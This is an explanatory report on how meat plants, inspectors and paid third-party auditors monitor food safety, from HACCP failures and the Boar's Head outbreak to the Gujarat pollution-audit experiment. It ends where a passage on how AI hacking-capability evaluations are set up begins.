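In August 2024 FSIS proposed much stronger consequences for failing a test. Its Salmonella Framework would have declared raw chicken, ground chicken and ground turkey adulterated, and so illegal to sell, if they contained certain levels and serotypes of the bacteria. CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry* gives the level as 10 colony-forming units (roughly, living bacteria) per gram. Slaughter plants would also have had to test birds early in processing and again after chilling, and send the results to FSIS. Comparing the two results shows how much a plant reduces contamination, which FSIS could not tell from its tests at Supreme Beef.

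FSIS withdrew the proposal on 25 April 2025. It had received 7,089 comments, most from organised letter-writing campaigns (Federal Register, 2025). The most debated issues included whether the law allowed such a standard, whether FSIS had chosen the right levels and serotypes, and what the rules would cost small producers. The agency said it still wanted to reduce Salmonella illness but needed to reconsider its approach. It added in a *Special Alert* (FSIS, 2025) that it would evaluate whether to update the existing performance standards.

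A narrower rule survived, but FSIS has not enforced it with tests. It covers raw breaded stuffed chicken, which people can easily mistake for cooked. Under FSIS's *Salmonella Not Ready-To-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2024), these products are adulterated if they contain at least one colony-forming unit of Salmonella per gram. FSIS planned to test the raw chicken before the plant stuffed and breaded it. Quality Assurance Magazine's *USDA indefinitely delays Salmonella testing program for raw breaded stuffed chicken* reports that the agency postponed the start of testing from May to November 2025, and then indefinitely.

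The stated reason is that the available tests produce too many false positives, especially at low levels of contamination. But in 2024 FSIS had identified one commercial test kit as accurate for this purpose. In June 2026 Consumer Reports asked the USDA to release the data behind that judgement (*USDA Letter on NRTE Breaded Stuffed Chicken*, Consumer Reports, 2026). A test's accuracy matters more when a single result can make a batch illegal to sell than when the result is one of 51 that go into a rating.

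The types of Salmonella on poultry have also changed. The New Lede's *More dangerous, drug-resistant salmonella rising in US poultry* reports an analysis of government data by Farm Forward, a group that campaigns against factory farming. It found that the three serotypes that most often make people ill rose from 25 per cent of the Salmonella found on poultry in 2014 to 68 per cent in 2025. The USDA points out that the share of chicken samples with any Salmonella halved between 2017 and 2021 and then held steady. Even if the overall rate had halved between 2014 and 2025, the share of samples carrying one of those three serotypes would still have risen by about a third. Gail Hansen, a former state public health veterinarian, told The New Lede that the industry had concentrated on eliminating the types that sicken chickens, and that types harmful to people had taken their place.

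The latest American initiative relies on process controls and relaxes some testing. *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (The Poultry Site, 2026) describes a pilot that FSIS announced in June 2026. Participating plants can measure Salmonella at successive points along the line or add validated critical control points for Salmonella to their HACCP plans. Plants may also ask to test carcasses less often. If a plant bases that request on measurements along its line, it must count the Salmonella at every point, not just record whether the bacteria are present.

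## How has self-monitoring by meat plants failed?

Meat plants running HACCP have failed to identify their hazards, keep honest records, react to bad results and stop problems from coming back. Inspectors often had enough information to notice these failures. A separate dispute concerns slaughterhouses where the USDA has let company employees take over part of carcass inspection.

### Plans that left out the main hazard

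Many of the first HACCP plans were poor. GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (2002) describes in-depth reviews that FSIS carried out in 2000 and 2001 at 47 plants it considered potentially serious risks. Most had failed two sets of Salmonella tests in a row. FSIS found significant violations in the plans of 44 plants. The hazard analysis was incomplete at 42, and the plan did not adequately identify critical control points at 35. Fifteen plants had not listed the pathogen that prompted the review as a hazard reasonably likely to occur.

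Some managers had misunderstood the system. One plant based its hazard analysis on what its staff happened to know. Another recognised that live animals could bring in dangerous bacteria, but named USDA inspection as the control, even though the inspectors were supposed to be checking the company's controls.

FSIS picked those 47 plants because they were in trouble, so they don't show how common bad plans were. Random samples in three FSIS districts are a better guide. At 51 of 56 plants (91 per cent), inspectors had failed to record basic deficiencies in the plan, most often a lack of evidence for the hazard analysis. Without that evidence, nobody can tell whether the plan would work, though its absence does not itself make the meat unsafe.

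FSIS did not expect its inspectors to judge the science, because they lacked the training. It created the post of consumer safety officer to do this, but had filled only 32 posts by May 2002, when one official thought it might need 500. After these officers reviewed 59 plants in one district, FSIS suspended three plants, threatened action against 17 and told another 24 to reassess their plans.

Ordinary inspectors recorded no HACCP violations at 55 per cent of the country's plants in fiscal year 2001. FSIS officials told GAO that this surprised them, and one said there are no perfect plants. At 10 of 43 plants where the in-depth reviews found serious problems in carrying out their HACCP plans, inspectors had recorded no violations in the previous 12 months. A record without violations could therefore mean that the plant was good or that the inspector did not know what to look for.

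The USDA accepted the recommendations but thought the report gave it too little credit for its progress. HACCP's supporters can fairly defend the switch by arguing that the old system was no better at finding Salmonella, but that does not justify leaving Salmonella out of a plant's HACCP plan.

### Records taken at face value

In September 2005 an outbreak of E. coli O157 in South Wales made 157 people ill, most of them children, and killed a five-year-old boy. Craft Butchers' *Pennington reports on Ecoli O157 outbreak in Wales* gives figures of 31 hospital admissions and 44 affected schools. The source was John Tudor and Son, a butcher that supplied cooked meat for school meals. The firm had used one vacuum-packing machine for both raw and cooked meat, which probably let the bacteria pass between them.

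The bacteriologist Hugh Pennington led a public inquiry, which reported in 2009. According to FarmingUK, he found that the owner, William Tudor, had falsified important food safety records, and the inquiry heard that Tudor had "misled and lied to" inspectors. Pennington also criticised Bridgend council's inspectors for missing fundamental flaws in the firm's HACCP plan. The Independent's *One butcher to blame for fatal E.coli outbreak* reports that they also missed clues about how the business was run.

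The officers could easily have checked some of what they missed. barfblog's *E.coli butcher* describes a hearing at which one officer admitted never verifying Tudor's claim that his staff held food hygiene certificates. Tudor had admitted that they were never trained. Another officer, responsible for advising on the HACCP plan, had been in the job only a few months when he took over supervision of the firm.

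A dishonest firm is a particular problem for a process audit, because the firm writes much of the evidence. Inspectors can counter this by comparing the records with something the firm does not control, such as their own thermometer readings or a conversation with the person on the packing line. Pennington concluded that the hygiene rules already in force should have been enough to prevent the outbreak, which supports the view that enforcement failed. barfblog's *E. coli report* quotes his disappointment that his recommendations after an earlier outbreak in Wishaw, Scotland, which killed 17 people, had not prevented this one. It also reports his finding that a slaughterhouse was allowed to keep operating despite long-standing, repeated failures.

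Outright fraud is hard to count, but several data sets show that plants' own tests find contamination less often than the government's. In the European Union, both slaughterhouses and the authorities sample carcasses for Salmonella. *The European Union One Health 2021 Zoonoses Report* found that the authorities' samples were positive significantly more often, especially for chickens and turkeys. *Survey of U.S. broiler establishments on Campylobacter Performance standards for parts* found a similar gap for Campylobacter in American chicken plants.

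| Product | Meets the Campylobacter standard on FSIS samples | Meets it on the plant's own samples |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken carcasses | 62% | 71% |
| Chicken parts | 49% | 69% |

The gap does not prove that plants cheat, because they may sample at a different time of day or use a different laboratory method from the regulator. The European report calls for research into the reasons. Whatever the cause, a regulator that saw only the plants' figures would think chicken was cleaner than official tests suggest.

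### Treating each warning separately

Maple Leaf Foods, a large Canadian company, tested its plants more than the law required. Its president told a subcommittee of the House of Commons of Canada that it took over 3,000 environmental samples a year. FSIS takes at most 12 routine product samples a year from an American plant making ready-to-eat meat. No government agency is likely to monitor a plant as often as the plant can monitor itself, which is one of the best arguments for making plants responsible for monitoring.

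Tests at Maple Leaf's Bartor Road plant in Toronto gave warning of a Listeria outbreak. They were occasionally positive for the bacteria from February to July 2008, according to a Government of Canada (2009) chronology based on an investigation led by Sheila Weatherill. The earliest illness linked to the outbreak began on 3 June, and the first death came on 17 June. In all, 57 people had confirmed infections and 22 died.

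After each positive test, employees cleaned the area until a test came back negative. But the bacteria were living deep inside the slicing machines, where ordinary cleaning did not reach, so they kept coming back. Suppose that bacteria in a slicer reach the swabbed surface one time in five. The chance of three clean swabs in a row is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent, so a plant that stops investigating after three clean swabs would miss them about half the time. But if it keeps a record for each machine, it will notice that the same slicer tests positive every few weeks.

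Maple Leaf later accepted this criticism. In the Manitoba Co-operator's *Listeria Warning Signs Missed*, a representative blames the company's failure to look for patterns and root causes more than any failure of inspection. Weatherill agreed that the plant had not reacted properly to earlier evidence of contamination. The Western Producer reports that she also doubted whether the Canadian Food Inspection Agency had enough resources or properly trained inspectors.

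The inspectors had little chance to spot the pattern because Canadian rules did not require the company to do these tests or to report positive results. Since 2009, plants making ready-to-eat meat have had to do both. This keeps the advantage of frequent testing by the plant and lets someone outside the company ask why one machine keeps failing.

### Repeated violations at Boar's Head

Sixteen years later, Listeria in liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, infected 61 people in 19 American states. Sixty of them went to hospital and 10 died, according to FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025). The officials responsible for this plant, unlike the Canadian inspectors, had known for years that it was dirty.

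An in-depth FSIS assessment in September 2022 found meat residue on surfaces that the plant had already cleaned and approved, water beading on ceilings, holes in walls and floors, and beetles in a hallway. Meat+Poultry reports that the 2022 records described an "imminent threat". The assessment warned that such problems could affect the plant's ability to make safe food if the plant did not deal with them. But it concluded that "No follow up visit is necessary", as quoted in *Has FSIS been “asleep at the switch” since 2022?*, a Marler Blog post by a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning. A company spokeswoman said that no enforcement action followed, according to the Washington Examiner's *USDA flagged safety and health violations in Boar’s Head plant*.

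When the outbreak investigation reached the plant in July 2024, an FSIS officer summarised what the agency had on file. The table below is based on that document, FSIS (2024).

| Information on file | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Violations, January to July 2024 | 35 in 1,048 inspection tasks (3.3%) |
| Violations of the rules FSIS uses for its alerts, April to June | 1.47%, below the early-warning level of 2.49% |
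| Government tests of the plant's products, past six months | All acceptable |
| Consumer complaints, past year | None |
| Formal enforcement action, past six months | None |

The 35 violations included black mould, flies, blood on a floor, dripping condensation and nine occasions when inspectors found meat residue on equipment before the day's work began. Listeria thrives in wet places, and on dirty equipment it can form films that only scrubbing removes. Yet the plant looked acceptable on every measure that might have triggered action.

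FSIS sampled the plant's products only once a month, its highest routine frequency, so clean results gave little reassurance. If one in ten products had carried Listeria, there would still have been a 53 per cent chance that six monthly samples were all clean, and a 28 per cent chance that twelve were. Even during the outbreak, when investigators took 81 samples in two days, only one was positive, from a pallet jack (a trolley for moving goods) that travelled between the raw and cooked areas. All 20 product samples were clean. State laboratories in Maryland and New York found the outbreak strain in packages of liverwurst, after outcome surveillance had shown them where to look. CBS News' *USDA cut back on listeria testing nationwide* reports that the department had cut its planned testing across the country the year before, though it said this made little difference at Jarratt.

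The plant also tested its own surfaces for Listeria. When it got an initial positive, employees cleaned the spot and swabbed it again, without further tests to identify the bacteria. Maple Leaf had done something similar. FSIS blacked out the results when it released the document, so the public can't see whether they showed a pattern. The plant relied entirely on sanitation to control Listeria, so it had no working defence when it was dirty. It neither treated the meat after cooking to kill bacteria nor added anything to slow their growth, although FSIS's rules recognise both methods.

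The inspectors at Jarratt dealt with the violations individually, and the plant had to restore clean conditions each time, but nobody escalated. FSIS concluded that inspectors need to recognise when separate violations add up to a breakdown of the whole system. The inspectors were Virginia state employees working under an agreement with FSIS, but they had the same training and duties as federal inspectors, so the arrangement does not obviously explain the failure.

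The agency had known about this weakness for more than 20 years. In 2002 GAO examined 1,180 violation records from 16 plants and found that inspectors had marked 559 as repeats. Inspectors used no consistent definition of a repeat, and the database could not produce a summary for managers. FSIS promised clear criteria and better software. GAO also found that FSIS often suspended a plant and provisionally lifted the suspension on the same day. FSIS guidance limited this provisional status to 90 days, but in three districts it lasted 10 months on average. Plants that failed two sets of Salmonella tests passed a third set an average of 20 months after the first failure. FSIS still had its full powers for most of that period, before the Supreme Beef ruling weakened them.

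Defenders of HACCP can reasonably describe Boar's Head as a failure of enforcement. Inspectors saw the problem, and FSIS had the legal power to stop production, which it used within hours of the first confirmed positive test from a shop. But HACCP relies on plants to correct their own problems, which makes it easy to accept one more promise to clean up. Fortune (2025) reports that newly released records prompted members of Congress to allege a culture of non-compliance at the company that might extend beyond Jarratt.

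FSIS has since told inspectors to check every ready-to-eat plant each week for warning signs such as leaks, building work and positive results from the company's own tests. Supervisors must now visit in person when an assessment finds systemic problems. The agency's laboratories test for all species of Listeria, most of them harmless, because a plant where any of them thrives could also harbour the dangerous one. FSIS also said it would consider making plants submit their test results routinely, as Canada had begun to require. In October 2026 it announced more testing at shop deli counters (Beach, 2026, *USDA to expand testing at deli counters*).

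The plant reopened in February 2026. *USDA Taking Over Boar's Head Inspections From State Officials* (Henderson, 2025) reported that FSIS had arranged to inspect it directly. The USDA's inspector general opened a review of the agency's conduct in October 2024, and the Justice Department considered criminal charges. In *I asked USDA where the Boar's Head criminal investigation stands*, Marler (2026), the same victims' lawyer, says FSIS sent 78 pages that did not answer the question.

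### Do recorded violations predict contamination?

FSIS already tries to use violations to find the next Boar's Head before anyone falls ill. Each year it selects "public health regulations", rules that plants break more often in the 90 days before a positive test or an enforcement action. FSIS's *FY2025 Public Health Regulations* (2024) started with 185 rules related to process control and compared how often inspectors found violations at plants about to have a positive result and at plants that had none all year. It kept a rule if the odds of a violation were at least three times as high in the first group and the difference was statistically significant.

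Sixty-seven rules qualified. On average, plants that went on to have a positive test or enforcement action broke them 16 times as often as plants with neither. For example, inspectors checking whether plants kept food-contact surfaces clean found violations in 12 per cent of checks before a positive Salmonella test and in 3 per cent at plants without one.

The figure of 16 overstates how well violations predict contamination, because FSIS chose the rules for having a large gap and then measured the gap in the same data. Even if violations and contamination were unrelated, some rules would look predictive by chance. A fairer test would be to choose the rules using one year's data and measure the gap in the next year's. FSIS did not report that test, but 50 of the 63 rules on the previous year's list qualified again, which suggests that chance is not the main explanation.

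The gap may have other explanations. The Salmonella comparison pools every kind of product, so the group with positives may include more slaughterhouses and poultry plants, which have more Salmonella and are subject to more rules. For whole chickens alone, only five rules qualified, and none was about general cleanliness. Plants with positives averaged more than five each during the year, so the 90 days before one positive will often include the weeks after another, when inspectors may be searching harder for violations. FSIS notes that correlation does not necessarily mean higher risk.

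To find problem plants, the agency combines the selected rules into one violation rate for each plant and compares it with similar plants. The early-warning level is

exp(*m* + 1.5*s*)

where *m* is the average of the logarithms of the plants' violation rates and *s* is their standard deviation. A higher level, using 2*s*, can lead to a full review. In early 2024 only 171 of 5,620 plants, or 3 per cent, were above the early-warning level for fiscal 2025.

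This kind of threshold flags plants that stand out from the rest, so it can miss dangerous plants that don't. If violations became more common everywhere, the threshold would rise too. The threshold also depends on how thoroughly inspectors record what they see. Boar's Head's rate would have had to be about 1.7 times as high to reach the early-warning level. According to its *Constituent Update* (2025), FSIS decided to compare plants within four groups instead of two for fiscal 2026, which should at least make the comparisons fairer.

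Rare hazards are hard to predict, even with a good predictor. About 0.19 per cent of FSIS's routine samples of ready-to-eat food in fiscal 2023 contained Listeria monocytogenes, the species that causes illness. If a plant with a bad violation record had ten times that rate, about 98 per cent of its samples would still be free of it. Violations are therefore more useful for deciding where to send an expert than for deciding which meat is unsafe.

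Evidence from fish processing also suggests that what inspectors do after finding a violation matters. *Strengthening the efficacy of official food control improves Listeria monocytogenes prevention* studied about 2,800 inspected items at 21 fish-processing plants. It recorded whether inspectors set a deadline for correcting each violation, whether they came back to check and whether the problem recurred. It concluded that more effective official control helps prevent Listeria. This only modestly supports the point that Boar's Head suggests, because the study covered just 21 plants and they processed fish rather than meat.

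### Company employees on the slaughter line

The 1996 rule left government inspectors in charge of examining carcasses. In 1997 the USDA announced a pilot, the HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project (HIMP), in which plant employees would first sort out diseased and dirty carcasses and government inspectors would verify their work. GAO explained in 2001 that the department wanted to rely less on inspection by sight, touch and smell and move its staff to tasks that did more to prevent illness.

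The inspectors' union sued, and in *AFGE v. Glickman* (2000) a federal appeals court ruled that the law required government inspectors to examine the carcasses themselves, not just watch plant employees do it. The USDA then put one inspector at the end of each line to look at every carcass after the employees had sorted it. The same court accepted this arrangement in 2002.

The pilot eventually covered 20 chicken plants, five turkey plants and five pig plants. It became the model for two permanent systems that plants can choose to join: the New Poultry Inspection System, which began in 2014, and a similar system for pigs, which began in 2019. In the pig system, employees also had to cut the lymph nodes under the jaw and feel the organs before the inspector saw the carcass. The 2026 rule ended these routine checks in all pig plants.

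FSIS was confident that the change was safe. The summary of its *Modernization of Swine Slaughter Inspection* (2019) says that protection "at least equivalent to the existing inspection system" has been demonstrated. Elsewhere, the rule says only that Salmonella on pigs is unlikely to increase and could decrease.

In 2001 GAO found that design flaws compromised the chicken pilot's results. The plants had volunteered, and there was no control group. Well-run plants may be more likely both to volunteer and to have clean meat, whoever sorts the carcasses. In 2013 GAO found that FSIS had evaluated the chicken pilot using two separate two-year periods, although the project had run for over a decade, and had not evaluated the turkey pilot at all. GAO also noted that plants did not have to give their sorters standardised training.

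Comparing Salmonella rates also reveals little about how well employees sort carcasses, because it would not detect missed tumours, abscesses or septic carcasses. Carcass inspectors could never see Salmonella, so moving the job to employees need not change how much of it gets through. This is the best reason to think the new systems did not increase illness from bacteria. Any reduction in Salmonella would have to come from the inspectors freed for other work, and the comparisons could not isolate that effect.

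In 2015 the Government Accountability Project, a group that represents whistleblowers, published sworn statements from inspectors at pig plants in the pilot. The inspectors said that plant sorters were poorly trained and overlooked faeces and diseased tissue, and that lines ran too fast for the mistakes to be caught. Two more pork inspectors made formal disclosures in 2019. Their testimony comes from a few plants, and their profession stood to lose jobs. But they were among the few outsiders who could watch the sorters every day. Sorters also face a pressure that inspectors do not, because every carcass they reject or delay costs their employer money.

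Official records partly support them. The USDA's inspector general reported in 2013 that three of the pilot's five pig plants were among the ten pig plants with the most violations between 2008 and 2011. But the pilot plants also had more inspectors away from the line looking for violations, so it is unclear from the count whether they were worse or just more closely inspected.

### Faster lines

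Self-monitoring has come with faster slaughter lines from the start. The chicken plants in the pilot could run at 175 birds a minute. In 2014 the USDA set the limit for the new poultry system at 140 after objections about worker injuries, but let the pilot plants keep their higher speed. From 2018 it gave waivers to other plants with good compliance records. The 2019 pork rule removed the limit of 1,106 pigs an hour, but a federal judge restored it in 2021 because the USDA had not properly considered worker safety.

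In February 2026 FSIS proposed the 175-bird limit for all chicken plants in the new system, along with a line-speed rule for pork, and took comments until 20 April, according to FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026). The National Chicken Council, an industry group, says three decades of federal research and industry data show that faster lines do not compromise food safety, the National Provisioner reports. Much of that evidence comes from plants that volunteered for the pilot or qualified for a waiver, so the finding may not hold for plants with worse records.

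At 175 birds a minute, the one inspector at the end of the line has about a third of a second for each bird, compared with 2.4 seconds for a lone inspector under the traditional procedure. This meets the legal requirement that a government inspector look at every carcass, but the inspector can catch little more than the sorters' obvious mistakes.

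## Do auditors paid by the audited company find the problems?

Both government inspectors and private auditors check food companies. Supermarkets and food manufacturers require their suppliers to pass private audits, and the supplier usually chooses and pays the auditor. The food lawyer Ronald Doering counts more than 500 firms that do these audits. Nine leading firms say they carry out over 200,000 audits and inspections a year.

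The best-known failures of these audits involved peanuts and melons, and the best experiment involved factory pollution. This evidence shows what can happen when a company pays its auditor, though none of it comes from meat plants.

### How a private food audit works

A food company can audit itself, a customer can audit its supplier, or an outside firm can do a third-party audit. *Audits and inspections are never enough* (Douglas Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2013) describes how third-party audits work and where they go wrong. The supplier collects quotes from audit firms and often chooses the cheapest, which probably spends the least time on site. The auditor then scores the plant and its paperwork against a private standard. AIB International, an American audit firm, considered more than 300 items and usually wrote reports of 10 to 20 pages.

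Customers use the audit result to decide whether to buy, though many do not read the report closely. Unlike an FSIS inspector, the auditor cannot demand records or stop production, and nobody has to tell the government if a plant fails. A supplier unhappy with its score can hire a different auditor next year.

The standard may also be low. The trade journalist Michael Garry quotes Jim Prevor, who writes about the produce industry, as saying that most audits test for standard industry practice, not best practice. Prevor asked whether anyone would accept a tougher audit that failed 80 per cent of the country's facilities.

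### Two suppliers with high marks

In 2008 and 2009, Salmonella in products from the Peanut Corporation of America made 691 people ill and killed nine. An AIB auditor had rated the company's plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior" in March 2008. The company knew he was coming, and the New York Times reported that he had less than a day to check the whole plant. His expertise was in fresh produce, and he did not know that peanuts could carry Salmonella.

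The company's own tests had found Salmonella in its products as early as June 2007, and the Food and Drug Administration determined that it had released products after positive tests, according to CIDRAP News' *Company officials silent as lawmakers air Salmonella outbreak*. Kellogg, one of its customers, had relied on AIB's 2007 and 2008 audits. Kellogg's chief executive told Congress that the audit reports mentioned none of the problems regulators later found, Supermarket News reported. Kellogg recalled more than seven million cases of food, at a cost of at least $65 million.

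Nestlé had sent its own auditors to inspect the company's facilities in 2002 and 2006, and rejected it as a supplier both times, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009). The 2002 report mentioned dead insects. The chairman of the congressional investigation said in a statement published by SooToday that the report's findings resembled those of federal investigators seven years later.

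Who paid the auditors may not explain why the buyer's auditors found more than the seller's. Nestlé's auditors came in different years and may have been more skilled. Georgia's state inspectors, whom the company did not pay, also found only minor problems at Blakely. In Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009), AIB's president pointed out that another auditor had also given the company a glowing report in 2008. That partly defends AIB, but it also makes it harder to blame the failure on one bad auditor.

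Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, scored 96 per cent and a "superior" rating in a private audit in July 2011. Shortly afterwards, people began to fall ill with Listeria from its cantaloupes. The CDC counted 147 infections and 33 deaths. Powell and colleagues suggest that the industry's standards may not have dealt properly with Listeria, because earlier research on cantaloupes had concentrated on Salmonella. If so, an independent auditor applying the same standard might also have given the farm a high score.

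Other companies had outbreaks after auditors rated them highly. An Iowa egg producer rated "superior" was linked to about 2,000 illnesses in 2010, and a snack maker rated "excellent" was linked to a Salmonella outbreak in 2007. The snack maker's audit had not covered its ingredient suppliers.

These cases cannot show how often audits fail. Most commercial food businesses have some kind of audit or inspection, so almost any company that causes an outbreak will have passed one. Powell and colleagues knew of no study that compared audit scores with later outbreaks. The closest evidence they cite is from Tennessee, where restaurants linked to outbreaks had government inspection scores no worse than those of other restaurants. To find out whether payment by the audited company distorts audit results, researchers need to change who pays and measure what happens.

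### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines auditors hired by the plants they audit in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The safeguards on paper were that no auditor could work for the same plant more than three years in a row and that the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

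Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. So some auditors were probably reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

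1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so average pay stayed the same.

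The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made repeat checks at some of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems. The table gives approximate shares, calculated from the researchers' estimates for all pollutants combined.

| System | Within the limit according to auditors | Within the limit according to repeat checks | Difference |
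|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hires and pays the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Assigned auditor, central pay, repeat checks | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80 per cent. Under the old system, auditors tended to report false readings just below the legal limit. For suspended particles, such as soot, 73 per cent of their readings lay between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the repeat readings. If plants had been keeping their pollution just within the limit, the repeat readings would have clustered there too.

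Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the improvement. But some false reporting continued. At plants under the new system, 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat readings.

### Did the plants become cleaner?

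About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants under both systems. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could easily have been due to chance.

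Average pollution fell without a clear rise in compliance because the dirtiest plants improved most but often remained above the limit. These plants also faced the greatest risk of punishment from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power over 70 per cent of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when pollution was less than 50 per cent above the limit. Truthful audits seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them, much as Salmonella results mattered more to chicken plants when a bad result had consequences.

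The result for emissions is less certain than that for false reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was only just statistically significant. They give reasons for thinking the extreme readings were genuine, including those plants' long records of violations. The experiment also lasted only two years, and they warn that auditors might eventually collude with the people who check them.

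### Which changes made the auditors more truthful?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Better-paid auditors could still invent readings if nobody repeated them. Repeat checks would be a weak deterrent if plants could still choose their auditor, because a reputation for leniency would bring in business. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the laboratory work would still have a reason to skip it.

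There is some separate evidence on two parts of the new system, accuracy pay and repeat checks. When accuracy pay began, the pollution levels auditors reported under the new system rose sharply, while those reported under the old system stayed flat. Auditors whose work at a plant under the old system had recently been rechecked became more accurate at other plants under that system, presumably because they realised it could happen again. Neither comparison was randomised, but both suggest that auditors respond to the chance that someone will check their work.

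The old rules already limited an auditor to three years at a plant, so rotation alone did not make auditors report honestly. Rotation may still help in other ways. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied restaurant inspections in Florida and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported more violations than those who had inspected it before. The restaurants did not pay these government inspectors, so the likely explanations include new inspectors noticing problems that earlier ones missed and some inspectors being stricter than others.

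### Tired inspectors and predictable visits

An inspector with no financial conflict can still be inconsistent. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, examined 12,017 government inspections of restaurants, shops and other food businesses in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. Inspectors recorded 3.15 per cent fewer violations with each successive visit in a day, and about 5 per cent fewer when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time.

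Inspectors also recorded 1.5 per cent more violations at a business for each violation they had found at the one before. Finding that a business had got worse made them stricter at the next one, but finding that it had improved did not make them more lenient.

These effects are small for any single visit. The average inspection found 2.4 violations, so inspectors would record about 2.2 at the fourth business of the day if it was as dirty as the first. The effects still matter when an agency compares businesses or decides which to visit again. The published version of the study, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, estimates that inspectors would detect 11 per cent more violations if the effects of fatigue and late finishes disappeared and the effect of the previous visit doubled.

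Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018) reports the researchers' estimate that this would prevent 19 million illnesses a year. That would be 40 per cent of all food poisoning in the United States. It is hard to believe that an 11 per cent increase in recorded violations would prevent so much illness, especially given the Tennessee finding. The researchers' practical suggestions, which do not depend on that estimate, are to limit inspectors to one or two visits a day and have them visit the riskiest places first.

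The timing of visits also affects how the people being inspected behave. American nursing homes improve staffing and care when inspectors come, but Chen and Dillender found that nearly all the improvement disappears as soon as the inspection ends. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi estimate that making the visits unpredictable could increase the homes' effort as much as inspecting them 12 per cent more often. The Peanut Corporation knew when its auditor would arrive at Blakely.

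### Would the same rules work for complex safety plans?

Pollution has a true level that a second engineer can measure, but a HACCP plan or other safety plan is harder to check because the auditor has to judge whether the company has identified the right hazards and whether its controls are good enough. Two competent auditors could honestly disagree. Duflo and colleagues say their results may not apply to other sectors.

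The conflict of interest probably also affects audits that rely on judgement. Credit rating agencies make complicated judgements about borrowers, who often pay for the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Relying on judgement also makes it easier for an auditor to be lenient, because an opinion is harder to prove false than a number.

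The remedies carry over less completely. Paying auditors for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare their reports with, and paying them for agreeing with a second team would give them a reason to report the conventional view. But a second auditor can check many parts of a safety plan as facts, such as whether the company's own laboratory had positive results that the first report left out, or whether employees take the measurements in the plan. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical scheme in which whoever employs the auditor secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. A regulator could use this for safety plans by arranging with a company to plant a known fault.

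The nursing home evidence is mildly encouraging. Chen and Dillender found that the ratings predicted which homes were better than others, even though care is as hard to reduce to one number as food safety management and the homes behaved better when inspectors came. The ratings probably didn't predict how good any home was on an ordinary day.

Changing auditors often is also expensive when a company is complex, because each new auditor has to learn how it works. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest assignments of more than a year for such companies. The regulator can still choose the auditor and control the fee when assignments are longer.

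None of these rules teaches an auditor what hazards to look for. Gujarat's auditors already had to have qualifications in engineering, chemistry and biology, and their main problem was the incentive to lie. The auditor at Blakely did not know that Salmonella was a hazard in peanuts, and he still would not have known if a central fund had paid him. Whoever assigns auditors therefore has to choose from people who understand the product. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests a similar arrangement for AI, with a pool of audit firms appointed according to their expertise, but does not measure how well such pools work.

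## What can tests of a model's outputs show, and what do they miss?

Evaluators test an AI model by watching it attempt a task, so the result does not depend on how the developer describes its own precautions. Tests of hacking ability are a useful example because governments, AI companies and independent evaluators all ran them in 2026.

### How an evaluation runs

Evaluators first choose a threat. For example, OpenAI calls the highest level of concern about hacking in its safety framework "Critical". A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

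The evaluators then build tasks that stand in for the threat. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences, and a complete attack takes 32 steps.

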